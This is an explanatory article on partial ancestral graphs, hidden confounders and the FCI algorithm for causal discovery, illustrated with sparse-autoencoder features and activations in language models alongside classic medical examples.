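# Partial ancestral graphs and latent confounders in causal discovery over neural network activations

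## Causal graphs, hidden common causes and network activations

Causal discovery tries to infer from data which variables cause which others, usually without experiments. The result is a graph whose points are variables and whose lines are causal relations. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) is a causal graph for cases where some causes may not have been recorded. It represents every causal structure that fits the pattern of dependence in the data, and it leaves a line's direction open where those structures differ. Biologists and epidemiologists have used such methods for decades. Since 2020 a few research groups have tried them on neural networks, with the network's inputs, outputs or activations as the variables. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that some part of a network computes for a given input.

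A correlation between two activations can have several causal explanations. Suppose a researcher studies a language model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many match a concept that a person can name. One feature is active on text about sport, another on text with numerical scores, and they rise and fall together over ten thousand prompts. The sport feature may drive the score feature, because a later layer computes scores partly from sport. Both may instead depend on something else, such as an unrecorded earlier feature for match reports. Or the correlation may come from the choice of prompts, if whoever assembled them kept only match reports with a final score and texts with neither sport nor numbers. All three can produce the same correlation, but switching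 off the sport feature would change the score feature only in the first case.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has an arrow from X to Y wherever X is a direct cause of Y, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, since adding an intermediate variable can turn one arrow into two. X is an ancestor of Y, and Y a descendant of X, if a series of arrows leads from X to Y. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and a latent confounder is one that was not recorded. According to *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019), an arrow from X to Y means that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y will vary together if an experimenter varies X, but not if the experimenter varies Y.

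Data without experiments carry no such information directly. What they do contain is independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third set of variables if, for anyone who already knows the third set, neither carries information about the other. Three arrangements of three variables show how this connects to arrows:

- In a chain, A → C → B, the influence of A reaches B through C. A and B are dependent, and become independent given C.
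- In a fork, A ← C → B, C is a confounder. Again A and B are dependent, and independent given C.
- In a collider, A → C ← B, two arrowheads meet at C. Here A and B are independent, and become *dependent* given C.

A collider differs from the other structures because conditioning on it can create an association between its causes. This happened with the hand-picked prompts. Whether a prompt entered the sample depended on both features, so analyzing only the sample amounts to conditioning on a common effect. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, give the example of graduate school, where two traits that are not associated in the population can be associated among students if both affect who attends.

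Some numbers help. Let the relations be linear, scale every variable to variance 1, and give each arrow a strength of 0.6. The partial correlation of A and B given C, which is the correlation left after removing the linear effect of C, is

ρ(AB·C) = (ρ(AB) − ρ(AC) ρ(BC)) / √((1 − ρ(AC)²)(1 − ρ(BC)²)).

| Structure | Correlation of A and B | Partial correlation given C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | 0.36 | 0 |
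| A ← C ← B | 0.36 | 0 |
| A ← C → B | 0.36 | 0 |
| A → C ← B | 0 | −0.56 |

The general rule for larger graphs is d-separation. A path is a sequence of distinct variables in which an arrow, pointing either way, joins each variable to the next. A set S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

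### From independences to a graph, and how far

Reading a graph off a table of independences takes assumptions, and three of them come up throughout this literature.

The causal Markov assumption is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. It follows that variables that are d-separated in the graph are conditionally independent in the data.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every conditional independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. Huber (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, gives an example where it fails. A training programme raises earnings, but socio-economic status affects both enrolment and earnings in a way that exactly offsets the gain, so training and earnings look unrelated. Spirtes and Zhang argue that such exact cancellation has probability zero if the arrows' strengths are drawn from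 any smooth distribution. This argument is reasonable for earnings but weaker for a neural network, where activations can be exact functions of one another.

Causal sufficiency means that every common cause of two recorded variables is also recorded. In the fork, {A, B, C} is sufficient and {A, B} is not. If the researcher did not record C, the correlation of 0.36 stays, and no recorded variable can remove it. An algorithm that assumes sufficiency then has to join A and B as if one caused the other. PAG-learning algorithms drop this assumption and add two symbols to their graphs. An edge with an arrowhead at each end represents dependence through a latent confounder, and a circle at the end of an edge means that the independences do not determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

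Even with all three assumptions and unlimited data, causal discovery usually yields a set of graphs. The first three rows of the table are identical because a chain, its reverse and a fork imply the same independences. Only the collider implies different ones. DAGs with the same d-separations are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Small Conditioning Sets* (2023) states that two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same pairs joined, ignoring direction) and the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. Some methods can narrow the set by using other properties of the data, such as non-Gaussian noise, but when the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the data contain no further information that could narrow it.

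*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) measures roughly the "direct" association between SAE features, with everything else held fixed. It records only whether each feature is on or off and fits an Ising model, a model from physics in which every pair of units has a coupling. Here, the coupling measures how dependent two features are after conditioning on all the others. This removes correlation that runs through other recorded features, but a coupling is symmetric, so it has no direction, and it cannot correct for an unrecorded feature. Conditioning on all the other features also includes conditioning on common effects, or colliders. As Glymour and colleagues point out about graphs of this general kind, this links pairs of variables that are in fact independent.

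Outside knowledge can shrink an equivalence class. Huber's example is time order, since later earnings cannot affect earlier training. A network has a similar order because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single run. This is an advantage over most sciences and fixes the direction of many edges, but it does not rule out hidden common causes. If the sport feature comes before the score feature, an unrecorded match-report feature could still come before both and cause them.

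### Observing and intervening

Conditioning on A = 1 means keeping only the inputs on which A was 1. Intervening means setting A to 1 on every input, whatever the network would have computed. The resulting distribution of B is usually written p(b | do(a)). In the chain A → C → B with strengths of 0.6, the average of B is 0.36 either way. In the fork, the average of B is 0.36 under conditioning but 0 under intervention, because A has no effect on B.

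Researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than on a person. The standard technique is activation patching, in which they replace an activation during a forward pass (one run from input to output), often with its value on another input, and measure what changes downstream. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that observational methods are still useful because patching requires so much computation. Patching needs one intervention per candidate edge, and two layers with 10,000 SAE features each have 100 million candidate edges between them. Gradient-based approximations reduce the computation per edge but still need backward passes through the model, while an observational method can cache the activations in one forward pass per input and do the rest with statistics.

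Observational analysis can replace interventions only if it predicts what they would do, and those predictions can be badly wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests SAE features in a controlled setting with known ground truth, and finds that a learned feature can match a true one in direction and still be causally inert. For five pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, removing the learned feature had exactly zero effect, although steering along the same direction worked. "Intervening on a feature" is therefore ambiguous, because removing a feature and amplifying it can give different results.

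### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its token embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Later layers take their input from that sum, so anything an early layer adds can affect many later components and is a candidate common cause of them.

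An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token j, a head computes a value vector v(j), a linear function of that token's residual stream. It also computes an attention matrix A, in which A(i, j) is the weight with which token i draws on token j. The weights are positive or zero and each row sums to 1. The head's result for token i is the weighted sum

r(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j),

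which a further linear map turns into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. In "the film dragged", for instance, the row for "dragged" might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so that the result for "dragged" comes mostly from the value vector of "film". The model computes the matrix afresh for every input.

GPT-type models generate text one token at a time. A mask sets the attention weight on every later token to zero, because a model in training to predict the next word must not have access to it. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the weighted sum for such a model only over positions up to the current one, i. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) contrasts this with BERT, an earlier model whose attention has no mask, so every token can draw on every other. Practitioners call the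 GPT mask a "causal mask", but the name refers to word order and is unrelated to causal graphs.

An SAE computes features from a vector of activations h, often the residual stream at one layer. The encoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function and z has many more entries than h. The decoder approximates h as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the gap between h and ĥ plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction.

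This procedure doesn't guarantee that the features are the variables the network actually uses, and it has trouble when concepts are correlated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows a subtler failure in a toy model with five true features, one of which correlates positively with the other four. The SAE recovered all five when it was allowed as many active features as there really were (two on average). When it was allowed fewer, its learned versions of the four each absorbed some of the fifth. A causal graph over such features would contain dependence introduced by the SAE.

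### Two graphs that are easy to confuse

"The causal graph of a transformer on a sentence" can mean two things.

One kind of causal graph represents the network's computation. Its nodes are activations, heads or features, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X during a forward pass changes Y. Yin and colleagues aim to find a simplified graph of this kind. In such a graph, a hidden common cause is an unrecorded component or something in the prompt.

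The other graph describes the process that produced the input. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) suppose that each input sequence came from its own structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. They use the attention matrix to look for that model's graph, whose nodes are the tokens. One application is recommendation, where the sequence is a user's past choices. An arrow from one film to another would mean that watching the first led the user to watch the second, and a latent confounder might be a taste that led the user to watch both.

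The arrows in these two graphs may differ. In a GPT-type model, computation runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, but a writer may well choose an early word because of the ending they have in mind. In BERT, computation runs both ways between every pair of tokens, which an acyclic graph over the tokens cannot represent. Testing the two graphs also takes different experiments. Deleting a film from a person's viewing history and rerunning the network shows how the recommendation depends on that film. Finding out whether the person would have skipped the next film if they hadn't watched the deleted one would require experiments on people or sequences from a known source.

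The two graphs are easy to confuse because the same data bear on both. Activations are normally deterministic for a given input, so all the variation across a dataset comes from the inputs. Sport and scores often appear together in newspapers, so features for them will correlate even if no part of the network connects them. A network that predicts text well may have internal dependences that mirror those in the text, but Rohekar and colleagues need an explicit assumption about training to infer one from the other.

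Some graphs mix the two. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, put human annotations of an image and a classifier's prediction into a single graph. Edges among the annotations describe birds or lungs, and edges into the prediction describe the classifier. They present the graph as a deliberately coarse approximation, since the classifier computes its prediction from pixels, not from the annotations.

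## What the edges of a partial ancestral graph mean

The marks on a PAG mean the same thing whether its variables are activations in a network or words in a sentence. They result from two simplifications. The first reduces a causal graph with hidden variables to a graph over the recorded variables alone, called the maximal ancestral graph (MAG). The second merges all the MAGs that imply the same conditional independences into a single PAG. Reading a PAG correctly mostly requires knowing what information each step discards.

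### Removing the hidden variables

Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, start from two successive experiments on the same patients. Treatment T1 affects outcome Y1, and treatment T2 affects outcome Y2. The patient's underlying health H, which nobody recorded, affects both outcomes. Both treatments are randomised and the first has no effect on the second outcome, so the full graph is

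T1 → Y1 ← H → Y2 ← T2.

In the data, T1 is independent of T2 and Y2, and T2 is independent of T1 and Y1. Every DAG over the four recorded variables that implies these independences also implies a false one. An analyst who insists on a DAG and respects the time order will therefore end up with an extra arrow from T1 to Y2, which hides that the first treatment doesn't affect the second outcome.

Richardson and Spirtes list several problems with including H explicitly in the model when little is known about the hidden variables. The data may not determine the model's parameters, conclusions can depend heavily on what the analyst assumed about H, and because the number of hidden variables is unlimited, there are infinitely many structures to search even for a few recorded variables. Ancestral graphs keep the search finite, though large. For six variables, *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral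 Graphs* (Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva et al., 2023) estimates about 130 million ancestral graphs, compared with 3.8 million DAGs.

Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, gives the construction of a MAG from a full graph in two steps:

1. Join two recorded variables A and B if there is an *inducing path* between them. This is a path on which every recorded variable between the two ends is a collider, and every collider is an ancestor of one of the ends. Such a path exists exactly when no set of other recorded variables d-separates A from B.
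2. Draw the edge as A → B if A is an ancestor of B in the full graph, as A ← B if B is an ancestor of A, and as A ↔ B if neither holds.

In the two experiments, Y1 ← H → Y2 is an inducing path, because the only variable between its ends is hidden. Neither outcome causes the other, so the edge is Y1 ↔ Y2. T1 and Y2 are independent, so there is no edge between them. The MAG is T1 → Y1 ↔ Y2 ← T2, which implies exactly the right independences.

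Now suppose the first outcome also affects the second, so that the full graph contains Y1 → Y2. T1 then influences Y2 through Y1. Conditioning on Y1 blocks that path, but Y1 is also a collider between T1 and H, so the same conditioning opens the path T1 → Y1 ← H → Y2. For example, let every variable have variance 1, let T1 and H each affect Y1 with strength 0.6, and let Y1 and H each affect Y2 with strength 0.4. The correlation of T1 and Y2 is then 0.24, and their partial correlation given Y1 is about −0.23. Conditioning on any other set of recorded variables also fails to make T1 and Y2 independent. The MAG therefore contains T1 → Y2, even though T1 influences Y2 only through Y1, which is in the graph. It also contains Y1 → Y2, but this edge doesn't show that H affects both variables, because step 2 gives each pair a single edge whose form depends on ancestry.

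### The two conditions, and m-separation

Every graph this construction produces satisfies the two conditions in the name. It is *ancestral*, meaning it has no directed cycle and no "almost directed cycle", where X ↔ Y and X is also an ancestor of Y. Any arrowhead at Y, on a single-headed or double-headed edge, therefore means that Y does not cause the variable at the other end.

It is also *maximal*, meaning that for every pair of variables without an edge, some set of the other variables separates them. DAGs always have this property, but a graph with bidirected edges may not. Suppose four variables are connected by C ↔ A ↔ B ↔ D, along with A → D and B → C. C and D have no edge between them, but no set of the other variables separates them. If B is not in the conditioning set, the path C ← B ↔ D connects them. If A is not in it, the path C ↔ A → D connects them. If both are in it, they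 are colliders on the path C ↔ A ↔ B ↔ D, and conditioning on them opens that path. Richardson and Spirtes prove that such a graph can always be made maximal by adding bidirected edges, and that there is only one way to do it. In this example, the added edge is C ↔ D.

"Separates" in the last paragraph means m-separation, which is d-separation with a broader definition of collider. A collider is any variable on a path where two arrowheads meet, including the arrowheads of bidirected edges. The rule for when a set blocks a path is otherwise the same, and a path that the set does not block is open. For example, in T1 → Y1 ↔ Y2 ← T2, Y1 is a collider on the path from T1 to Y2, so T1 and Y2 are independent but become dependent given Y1. Conditioning on Y1 alone leaves T1 and T2 independent, because Y2 still blocks the path between them, but conditioning on both Y1 and Y2 makes them dependent.

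The main theorem of Richardson and Spirtes is that m-separation in the MAG gives exactly the same independences among recorded variables as d-separation in the full graph. A MAG also keeps the ancestor relations, but it loses the number and position of the hidden variables and the distinction between direct and indirect influence.

### From one MAG to a class of them

Independences alone usually don't determine a single MAG, for the same reason that they don't determine a single DAG. Two MAGs are Markov equivalent if they have the same m-separations. Two DAGs are equivalent if they have the same skeleton and unshielded colliders, but MAGs must also meet a further condition, which *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) states in terms of "discriminating paths".

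The smallest case has four variables. Suppose X → W ↔ V and W → Y, V and Y share an edge of unknown type, and X and Y are not adjacent. Separating X from Y requires conditioning on W to block X → W → Y. But W is a collider between X and V, so conditioning on it opens the path from X to V. The separating set must then include V if the last edge is V → Y, but exclude V if the edge is V ↔ Y, because that makes V a collider. So we can tell from the independences whether V is a collider on the path X, W, V, Y, even though the usual test for unshielded colliders doesn't apply because W and Y are adjacent.

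A PAG summarizes a whole equivalence class of MAGs. In Zhang's definition, it joins the same pairs of variables as every MAG in the class. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead if all the MAGs have an arrowhead there, a tail if they all have a tail, and a circle otherwise. A PAG can be much more compact than a list of the MAGs, since one class may contain exponentially many of them (*PAG2ADMG*, 2016).

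Some authors use a looser definition. *Causal Structural Learning Via Local Graphs* (2021) allows several PAGs for the same class. One of these, the maximally informative PAG, has circles only at marks on which members of the class disagree. The others may also have circles at marks that every member shares. The orientation rules of the algorithm that produced a published graph determine which kind it is. The readings below assume the maximally informative PAG.

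### Reading an edge one end at a time

Leave selection aside for the moment. The mark at Y on an edge between X and Y answers one question, whether Y is an ancestor of X. An arrowhead means that it is not, in any member of the class. A tail means that it is, in every member. A circle means that Y is an ancestor of X in some members but not in others. Combining the two ends gives four kinds of edge:

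| Edge | Does X cause Y? | Does Y cause X? | Hidden common cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Yes | No | Possible, unless the edge is visible (see below) |
| X ↔ Y | No | No | Yes |
| X o→ Y | Undetermined | No | Yes if X does not cause Y, otherwise possible |
| X o–o Y | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes if neither causes the other, otherwise possible |

"Causes" here means causes directly or through other variables. If X is the sport feature of a language model and Y its score feature, X o→ Y would mean that switching off the score feature does not change the sport feature. The edge would not determine whether switching off the sport feature changes the score feature.

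A missing edge is also informative, and more definite than most edges. If X and Y have no edge between them, no hidden variable acts on both without going through a recorded variable, because such a variable would form an inducing path and so produce an edge.

If a selection variable determines which cases enter the sample, as with the hand-picked prompts, a tail at X on an edge with Y means that X is an ancestor of Y *or of the selection variable*, and an arrowhead at X means that X is an ancestor of neither. Selection also makes a fifth kind of edge possible, the undirected X — Y, with a tail at both ends. Zhang's paper on equivalence classes includes a sixth, o—, for pairs where only one tail is certain.

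An example that Zhang takes from the earlier literature shows how much this matters. A trial assigns patients at random to a drug (A) that doesn't work but has unpleasant side effects (E). Poor health, which nobody recorded, makes the side effects worse and slows recovery (R). Patients with severe side effects tend to drop out, so those who remain in the treatment group are healthier on average than the control group, and assignment and recovery are correlated among those who stay. In Richardson and Spirtes's construction, which also covers selection, the MAG over A, E and R has the edge A — E because both are ancestors of dropping out. It also has A → R, although the drug has no effect on recovery. The tail at A is there only because the drug affects who drops out.

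So where selection is possible, an arrow X → Y does not by itself establish that X causes Y. It does if another edge has an arrowhead at X, because X is then not an ancestor of any selection variable, and the tail can only mean that X is an ancestor of Y. In the trial, no edge has an arrowhead at A. Richardson and Spirtes prove that a MAG derived from a DAG has undirected edges only if there is selection, and bidirected edges only if there are hidden variables. But selection does not always produce an undirected edge. If the analyst records only A and R in the drug trial, the MAG has only the misleading arrow A → R. The PAG avoids this error because two dependent variables with nothing else in the graph always get A o–o R, which leaves both ends of the edge undetermined.

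### A chain with five explanations

Suppose now that a researcher records three features, sport (X), match report (Y) and score (Z), and finds exactly one independence among them: X and Z are independent given Y. The PAG is

X o–o Y o–o Z.

Without selection, this PAG stands for five MAGs. They differ in what would happen if the researcher intervened on one of the features:

| MAG | Changing X affects | Changing Y affects | Changing Z affects |
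|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y and Z | Z | nothing |
| X ← Y ← Z | nothing | X | X and Y |
| X ← Y → Z | nothing | X and Z | nothing |
| X ↔ Y → Z | nothing | Z | nothing |
| X ← Y ↔ Z | nothing | X | nothing |

The list follows from the equivalence conditions. Each edge can be →, ← or ↔, which makes nine combinations. Four of them have two arrowheads meeting at Y: X → Y ← Z, X → Y ↔ Z, X ↔ Y ← Z and X ↔ Y ↔ Z. These would make Y a collider, so X and Z would be independent before conditioning on Y and dependent after, which is the opposite of what the researcher found. That leaves five combinations, plus X — Y — Z, X — Y → Z and X ← Y — Z if selection is possible.

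A reader therefore can't fill in the circles independently. Each circle at Y is an arrowhead in some member of the class, but no member has an arrowhead at both. The left half of the PAG means that sport may cause match report, and the right half means that score may cause match report, but they can't both cause it. Zhang calls Y a *definite non-collider* here. The PAG encodes this in the missing edge between X and Z rather than in any single mark.

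If Y is not a collider, at least one of its two edges has a tail at Y, so Y causes X or Z or both. Changing Y therefore affects at least one of them in every row of the table. So even a PAG made up entirely of circles lets a researcher predict something about the outcome of an experiment. Two interventions would be enough to identify which of the five graphs is right. The researcher first changes Y. If both X and Z respond, the graph is X ← Y → Z. If only Z responds, changing X distinguishes the first row from the fourth. If only X responds, changing Z distinguishes the second from the fifth.

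Zhang's paper on equivalence classes also gives a procedure for filling in all the circles that always produces a member of the class. It changes the circle on every o→ edge to a tail and the circle on every o— edge to an arrowhead, then directs the o–o edges without creating a cycle or a new unshielded collider. For the chain, this gives the first three rows. The procedure adds no bidirected edges, so every class has at least one member whose only bidirected edges are those already marked ↔ in the PAG. The independences therefore never require a hidden cause on an edge that has a circle.

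A circle also doesn't show how probable a tail or an arrowhead is. The mark at X is a tail in one of the five MAGs, but that doesn't give a 20 per cent probability that sport causes match report, because the share depends only on which graphs are counted. If the researcher had ruled out hidden causes, only the first three rows would remain and the share would rise to 33 per cent, with no change in the data. Bazaluk and colleagues point out that Markov equivalent graphs all have the same likelihood, so the data give no reason to prefer one of them to another.

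Getting probabilities requires additional information. Bazaluk and colleagues train a neural network to sample ancestral graphs in proportion to how well they fit the data. They then ask an expert (a person or a language model) about selected pairs of variables and update the probabilities, allowing for wrong answers. Every graph in an equivalence class fits the data equally well, so any preference among the five chains would have to come from the expert.

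Knowledge about the variables can also rule out members. If the match-report feature is in an earlier layer than the other two, neither sport nor score can be one of its causes. This eliminates the first two rows of the table and fixes arrowheads at X and Z, so the edges become X ←o Y o→ Z. Three explanations remain, and two of them include a hidden common cause.

### What → and ↔ leave open

In a MAG or PAG, X → Y can represent an indirect effect, and X and Y may also share a hidden common cause, as Bazaluk and colleagues warn. Readers used to DAGs may misread the arrow as a direct effect, and often as an unconfounded one. In the two experiments above, T1 → Y2 represented an influence that ran entirely through Y1, and Y1 → Y2 joined two variables with a hidden common cause. Similarly, an arrow from a language model feature in layer 2 to one in layer 9 could represent a path through unrecorded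 features in between. Confounding could also lead a researcher to overestimate the effect. With the numbers given earlier, estimating the strength of Y1 → Y2 from the correlation between the two outcomes would give 0.64, well above the true strength of 0.4.

Given the usual assumptions and no selection, a bidirected edge X ↔ Y implies that some hidden variable is an ancestor of both X and Y. But the graph doesn't show how many such variables there are or what they are. In a network, the hidden cause could be an unrecorded feature, a whole attention head, or a property of the prompts that no single component represents.

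The edge X ↔ Y also locates the hidden variable only approximately. Zhang notes that the hidden variable may affect X or Y through other recorded variables rather than directly. The four-variable graph that needed a repair is an example. If each of its three original bidirected edges comes from its own hidden variable (L1 behind C ↔ A, L2 behind A ↔ B, and L3 behind B ↔ D), then no hidden variable acts directly on both C and D. The MAG still has the edge C ↔ D, but there is no fourth hidden variable behind it. Instead, all three hidden variables are common causes of C and D. L1, for example, affects C directly and D through A.

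### Visible edges

Some arrows rule out confounding. Zhang calls an arrow A → B *visible* if the graph contains a variable C that has no edge to B and is connected to A in one of two ways. Either an edge between C and A has an arrowhead at A, or a path from C to A ends in an arrowhead at A and every variable between them on the path is both a collider and a parent of B. If A → B is visible, no full graph behind the MAG has a hidden variable that directly causes both A and B; otherwise, at least one does. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) summarises a visible edge as one with no latent confounders between its ends.

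The simplest PAG with a visible edge has four variables. Z1 and Z2 are independent of each other, both affect X, and X affects Y:

Z1 o→ X ←o Z2, with X → Y.

Here Z1 plays the part of C, since it has an edge with an arrowhead at X and no edge to Y. This excludes a hidden common cause of X and Y. If there were one, H, then X would be a collider on the path Z1 → X ← H → Y, and conditioning on X would open that path. Z1 and Y would then be dependent given X, and the PAG would have an edge between them. This is the situation of T1, Y1 and Y2 in the modified experiment, where the partial correlation was −0.23. If the partial correlation of Z1 and Y given X is zero, there is no such H, assuming faithfulness, which rules out an influence that cancels exactly.

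Z2 is needed to orient the edges, because the other variables alone form the chain Z1 o–o X o–o Y, in which no mark is certain. The independence of Z1 and Z2 shows that X is a collider between them, which fixes both arrowheads at X. The edge between X and Y must then have a tail at X, since otherwise X would also be a collider between Z1 and Y. The circles at Z1 and Z2 stay, because either variable may cause X or merely share a hidden cause with it. Here each circle can be a tail or an arrowhead regardless of the other, so the class has four members, and X → Y is visible in all of them.

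For this graph, Zhang's rules for interventions give

p(y | do(x)) = p(y | x).

Intervening on X and conditioning on it therefore give the same distribution of Y. If X and Y are activations, a researcher could test this prediction by activation patching. If the arrow isn't visible, the two distributions may differ, and the researcher can predict only that changing X will make some difference to Y.

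Visibility is a property of single edges, and one PAG can contain arrows of both kinds. Zhang works through an example with five recorded variables: income, parents' smoking habits, smoking, genotype and lung cancer. A person's profession affects both income and smoking, and is hidden. The PAG contains the arrows smoking → lung cancer and genotype → lung cancer. The first is visible, since income has an edge with an arrowhead at smoking and no edge to lung cancer. Zhang's rules then give the effect of smoking from purely observational data, by averaging over genotypes g:

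p(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ_g p(cancer | smoking, g) p(g).

This works even if nobody recorded profession. The arrow from genotype to lung cancer is drawn the same way but isn't visible, so a hidden variable may affect both genotype and lung cancer. For that arrow, the rules do not permit replacing an intervention on genotype with the observed association, even after conditioning on smoking.

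## How the graph is learned from conditional independence tests

To draw a PAG, an algorithm has to determine which conditional independences hold, usually from a limited sample. The standard algorithm is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed from the PC algorithm, an earlier method that assumes no hidden common causes. FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge when a test indicates that the pair is independent. It then uses the deletions to work out the edge marks.

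A small example shows each step. A researcher records A, B, C and D but not L, and the data come from

B = A + L + noise,

D = C + L + noise.

A, C, L and the two noise terms are independent of one another and have variance 1. The full graph is A → B ← L → D ← C, the same shape as the graph for the two medical experiments in the last section. B and D each have variance 3 and share only L, so their correlation is 1/3. A and B have correlation 0.58, as do C and D. A and D have correlation 0, but their partial correlation given B is −0.25, because B is a collider between A and L.

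### Deleting edges

Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2011), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, set out the algorithm in detail. It starts from a complete graph with a circle at both ends of every edge, and tests each pair without conditioning on anything. Here it finds three independent pairs, A and C, A and D, and B and C. It deletes their edges and records for each pair the set of variables that made the two independent, called the separating set. In this case all three separating sets are empty. What remains is

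A o–o B o–o D o–o C.

FCI then tests the remaining edges with conditioning sets of one variable, then two, and so on. For an edge between X and Y, it draws these sets only from the current neighbours of X or the current neighbours of Y. In the example, it tests A and B given D (partial correlation 0.61), B and D given A and then given C (0.41 both times), and C and D given B (0.61). Each pair is dependent in every test, and no variable has enough neighbours left for a larger set.

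Restricting the conditioning sets to neighbours avoids many tests. Testing every pair of variables given every possible set of the others would take 24 tests for four variables and about 50 million for twenty.

### Orienting the colliders

FCI next looks for triples X, Y, Z in which Y has an edge to both X and Z, but X and Z have no edge between them. If Y were not a collider, the path through it would stay open without conditioning on Y, so every set that separates X from Z would have to include Y. If the separating set does not include Y, Y must be a collider, and FCI puts an arrowhead at Y on both edges.

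The separating set of A and D is empty, so B is a collider between them. The separating set of B and C is also empty, which makes D a collider between those two. The edge between B and D gets an arrowhead from each triple:

A o→ B ↔ D ←o C.

This is the correct PAG, and the bidirected edge is the evidence of L. FCI infers that B is a collider from the fact that A and D were independent without conditioning on B, so it doesn't need to compute the −0.25. That inference predicts the −0.25, so an analyst could use the value as a check.

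The circles at A and C stay, like those at Z1 and Z2 in the last section, because each variable may share a hidden cause with its neighbour rather than cause it. Colombo and colleagues use a three-variable example of this to show how PC goes wrong. PC outputs a graph in which the two outer variables cause the middle one, when in fact there are two hidden confounders and none of the recorded variables causes another.

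### Separators that are not neighbours

If there are no hidden variables, two variables without an edge between them always have a separating set among the neighbours of one of them. Hidden variables break this guarantee. A five-variable graph of a kind that Colombo and colleagues discuss has the path

X1 ← L1 → X2 ← X3 → X4 ← L2 → X5,

with L1 and L2 hidden, and two more arrows, X2 → X5 and X4 → X1. To separate X1 from X5, one has to condition on X2, which carries the influence of L1 to X5, and on X4, which carries the influence of L2 to X1. But X2 and X4 are both colliders on the long path, so conditioning on them opens it. Adding X3 closes it again. The separating set is therefore {X2, X3, X4}, although X3 is a neighbour of neither X1 nor X5. The search among neighbours misses it and leaves a superfluous edge.

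FCI therefore runs a second search. For each variable X, it collects every variable connected to X by a path on which each intermediate variable is either a collider or forms a triangle with its two neighbors on the path. Colombo and colleagues call this set Possible-D-SEP. FCI retests each remaining edge, conditioning on subsets of these larger sets. It then erases all the edge marks and orients the colliders again, because superfluous edges may have produced false colliders in the first round. In the A–B–D–C example, the second search adds tests such as whether B and D are independent given both A and C. Their partial correlation is 0.50, so the edge between them stays.

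This step usually takes the most computation. According to Colombo and colleagues, it becomes infeasible once the sets contain more than about 30 variables. Their faster variant, Really Fast Causal Inference (RFCI), skips the second search and makes a few additional checks before orienting edges. Its arrowheads and tails remain correct, but it may leave in extra edges. In one five-variable example, it returns an extra edge, X1 ↔ X5. It would return the same graph if a third hidden variable caused X1 and X5 directly, so someone looking for confounders cannot distinguish the two cases.

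### The remaining orientation rules

Once the colliders are in place, FCI applies further rules until none changes the graph. The A–B–D–C graph has nothing left to orient, so suppose the researcher also records E = D + noise, where this noise has variance 9. B and C are each independent of E given D, so the new edge starts as D o–o E.

Most of the work falls to a few rules. An asterisk below stands for any mark.

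- **Non-colliders.** If X \*→ Y o–\* Z, and X and Z have no edge between them, the second edge becomes Y → Z. The collider step has already ruled out a second arrowhead at Y. In the example, B ↔ D o–o E becomes B ↔ D → E, so D causes E.
- **No cycles.** If X → Y \*→ Z, or X \*→ Y → Z, and the edge between X and Z has a circle at Z, that circle becomes an arrowhead. A tail would make Z an ancestor of X and so contradict one of the arrowheads already there.
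- **Double triangles.** Suppose X and Z have no edge between them and both have an edge with an arrowhead at Y. Suppose also that W has edges to all three and is not a collider between X and Z. If the edge between W and Y has a circle at Y, it becomes an arrowhead. A tail there would, by the previous rule, force arrowheads at W and make it a collider after all.
- **Discriminating paths.** On the four-variable pattern from the last section and longer versions of it, FCI checks whether V is in the separating set of X and Y. If so, it draws V → Y, and otherwise it makes V a collider.
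- **Tails by transitivity.** If X → Y → Z and X o→ Z, the last edge becomes X → Z, since X is already an ancestor of Z.

Two more rules derive tails from longer paths, and three apply only when there may be selection.

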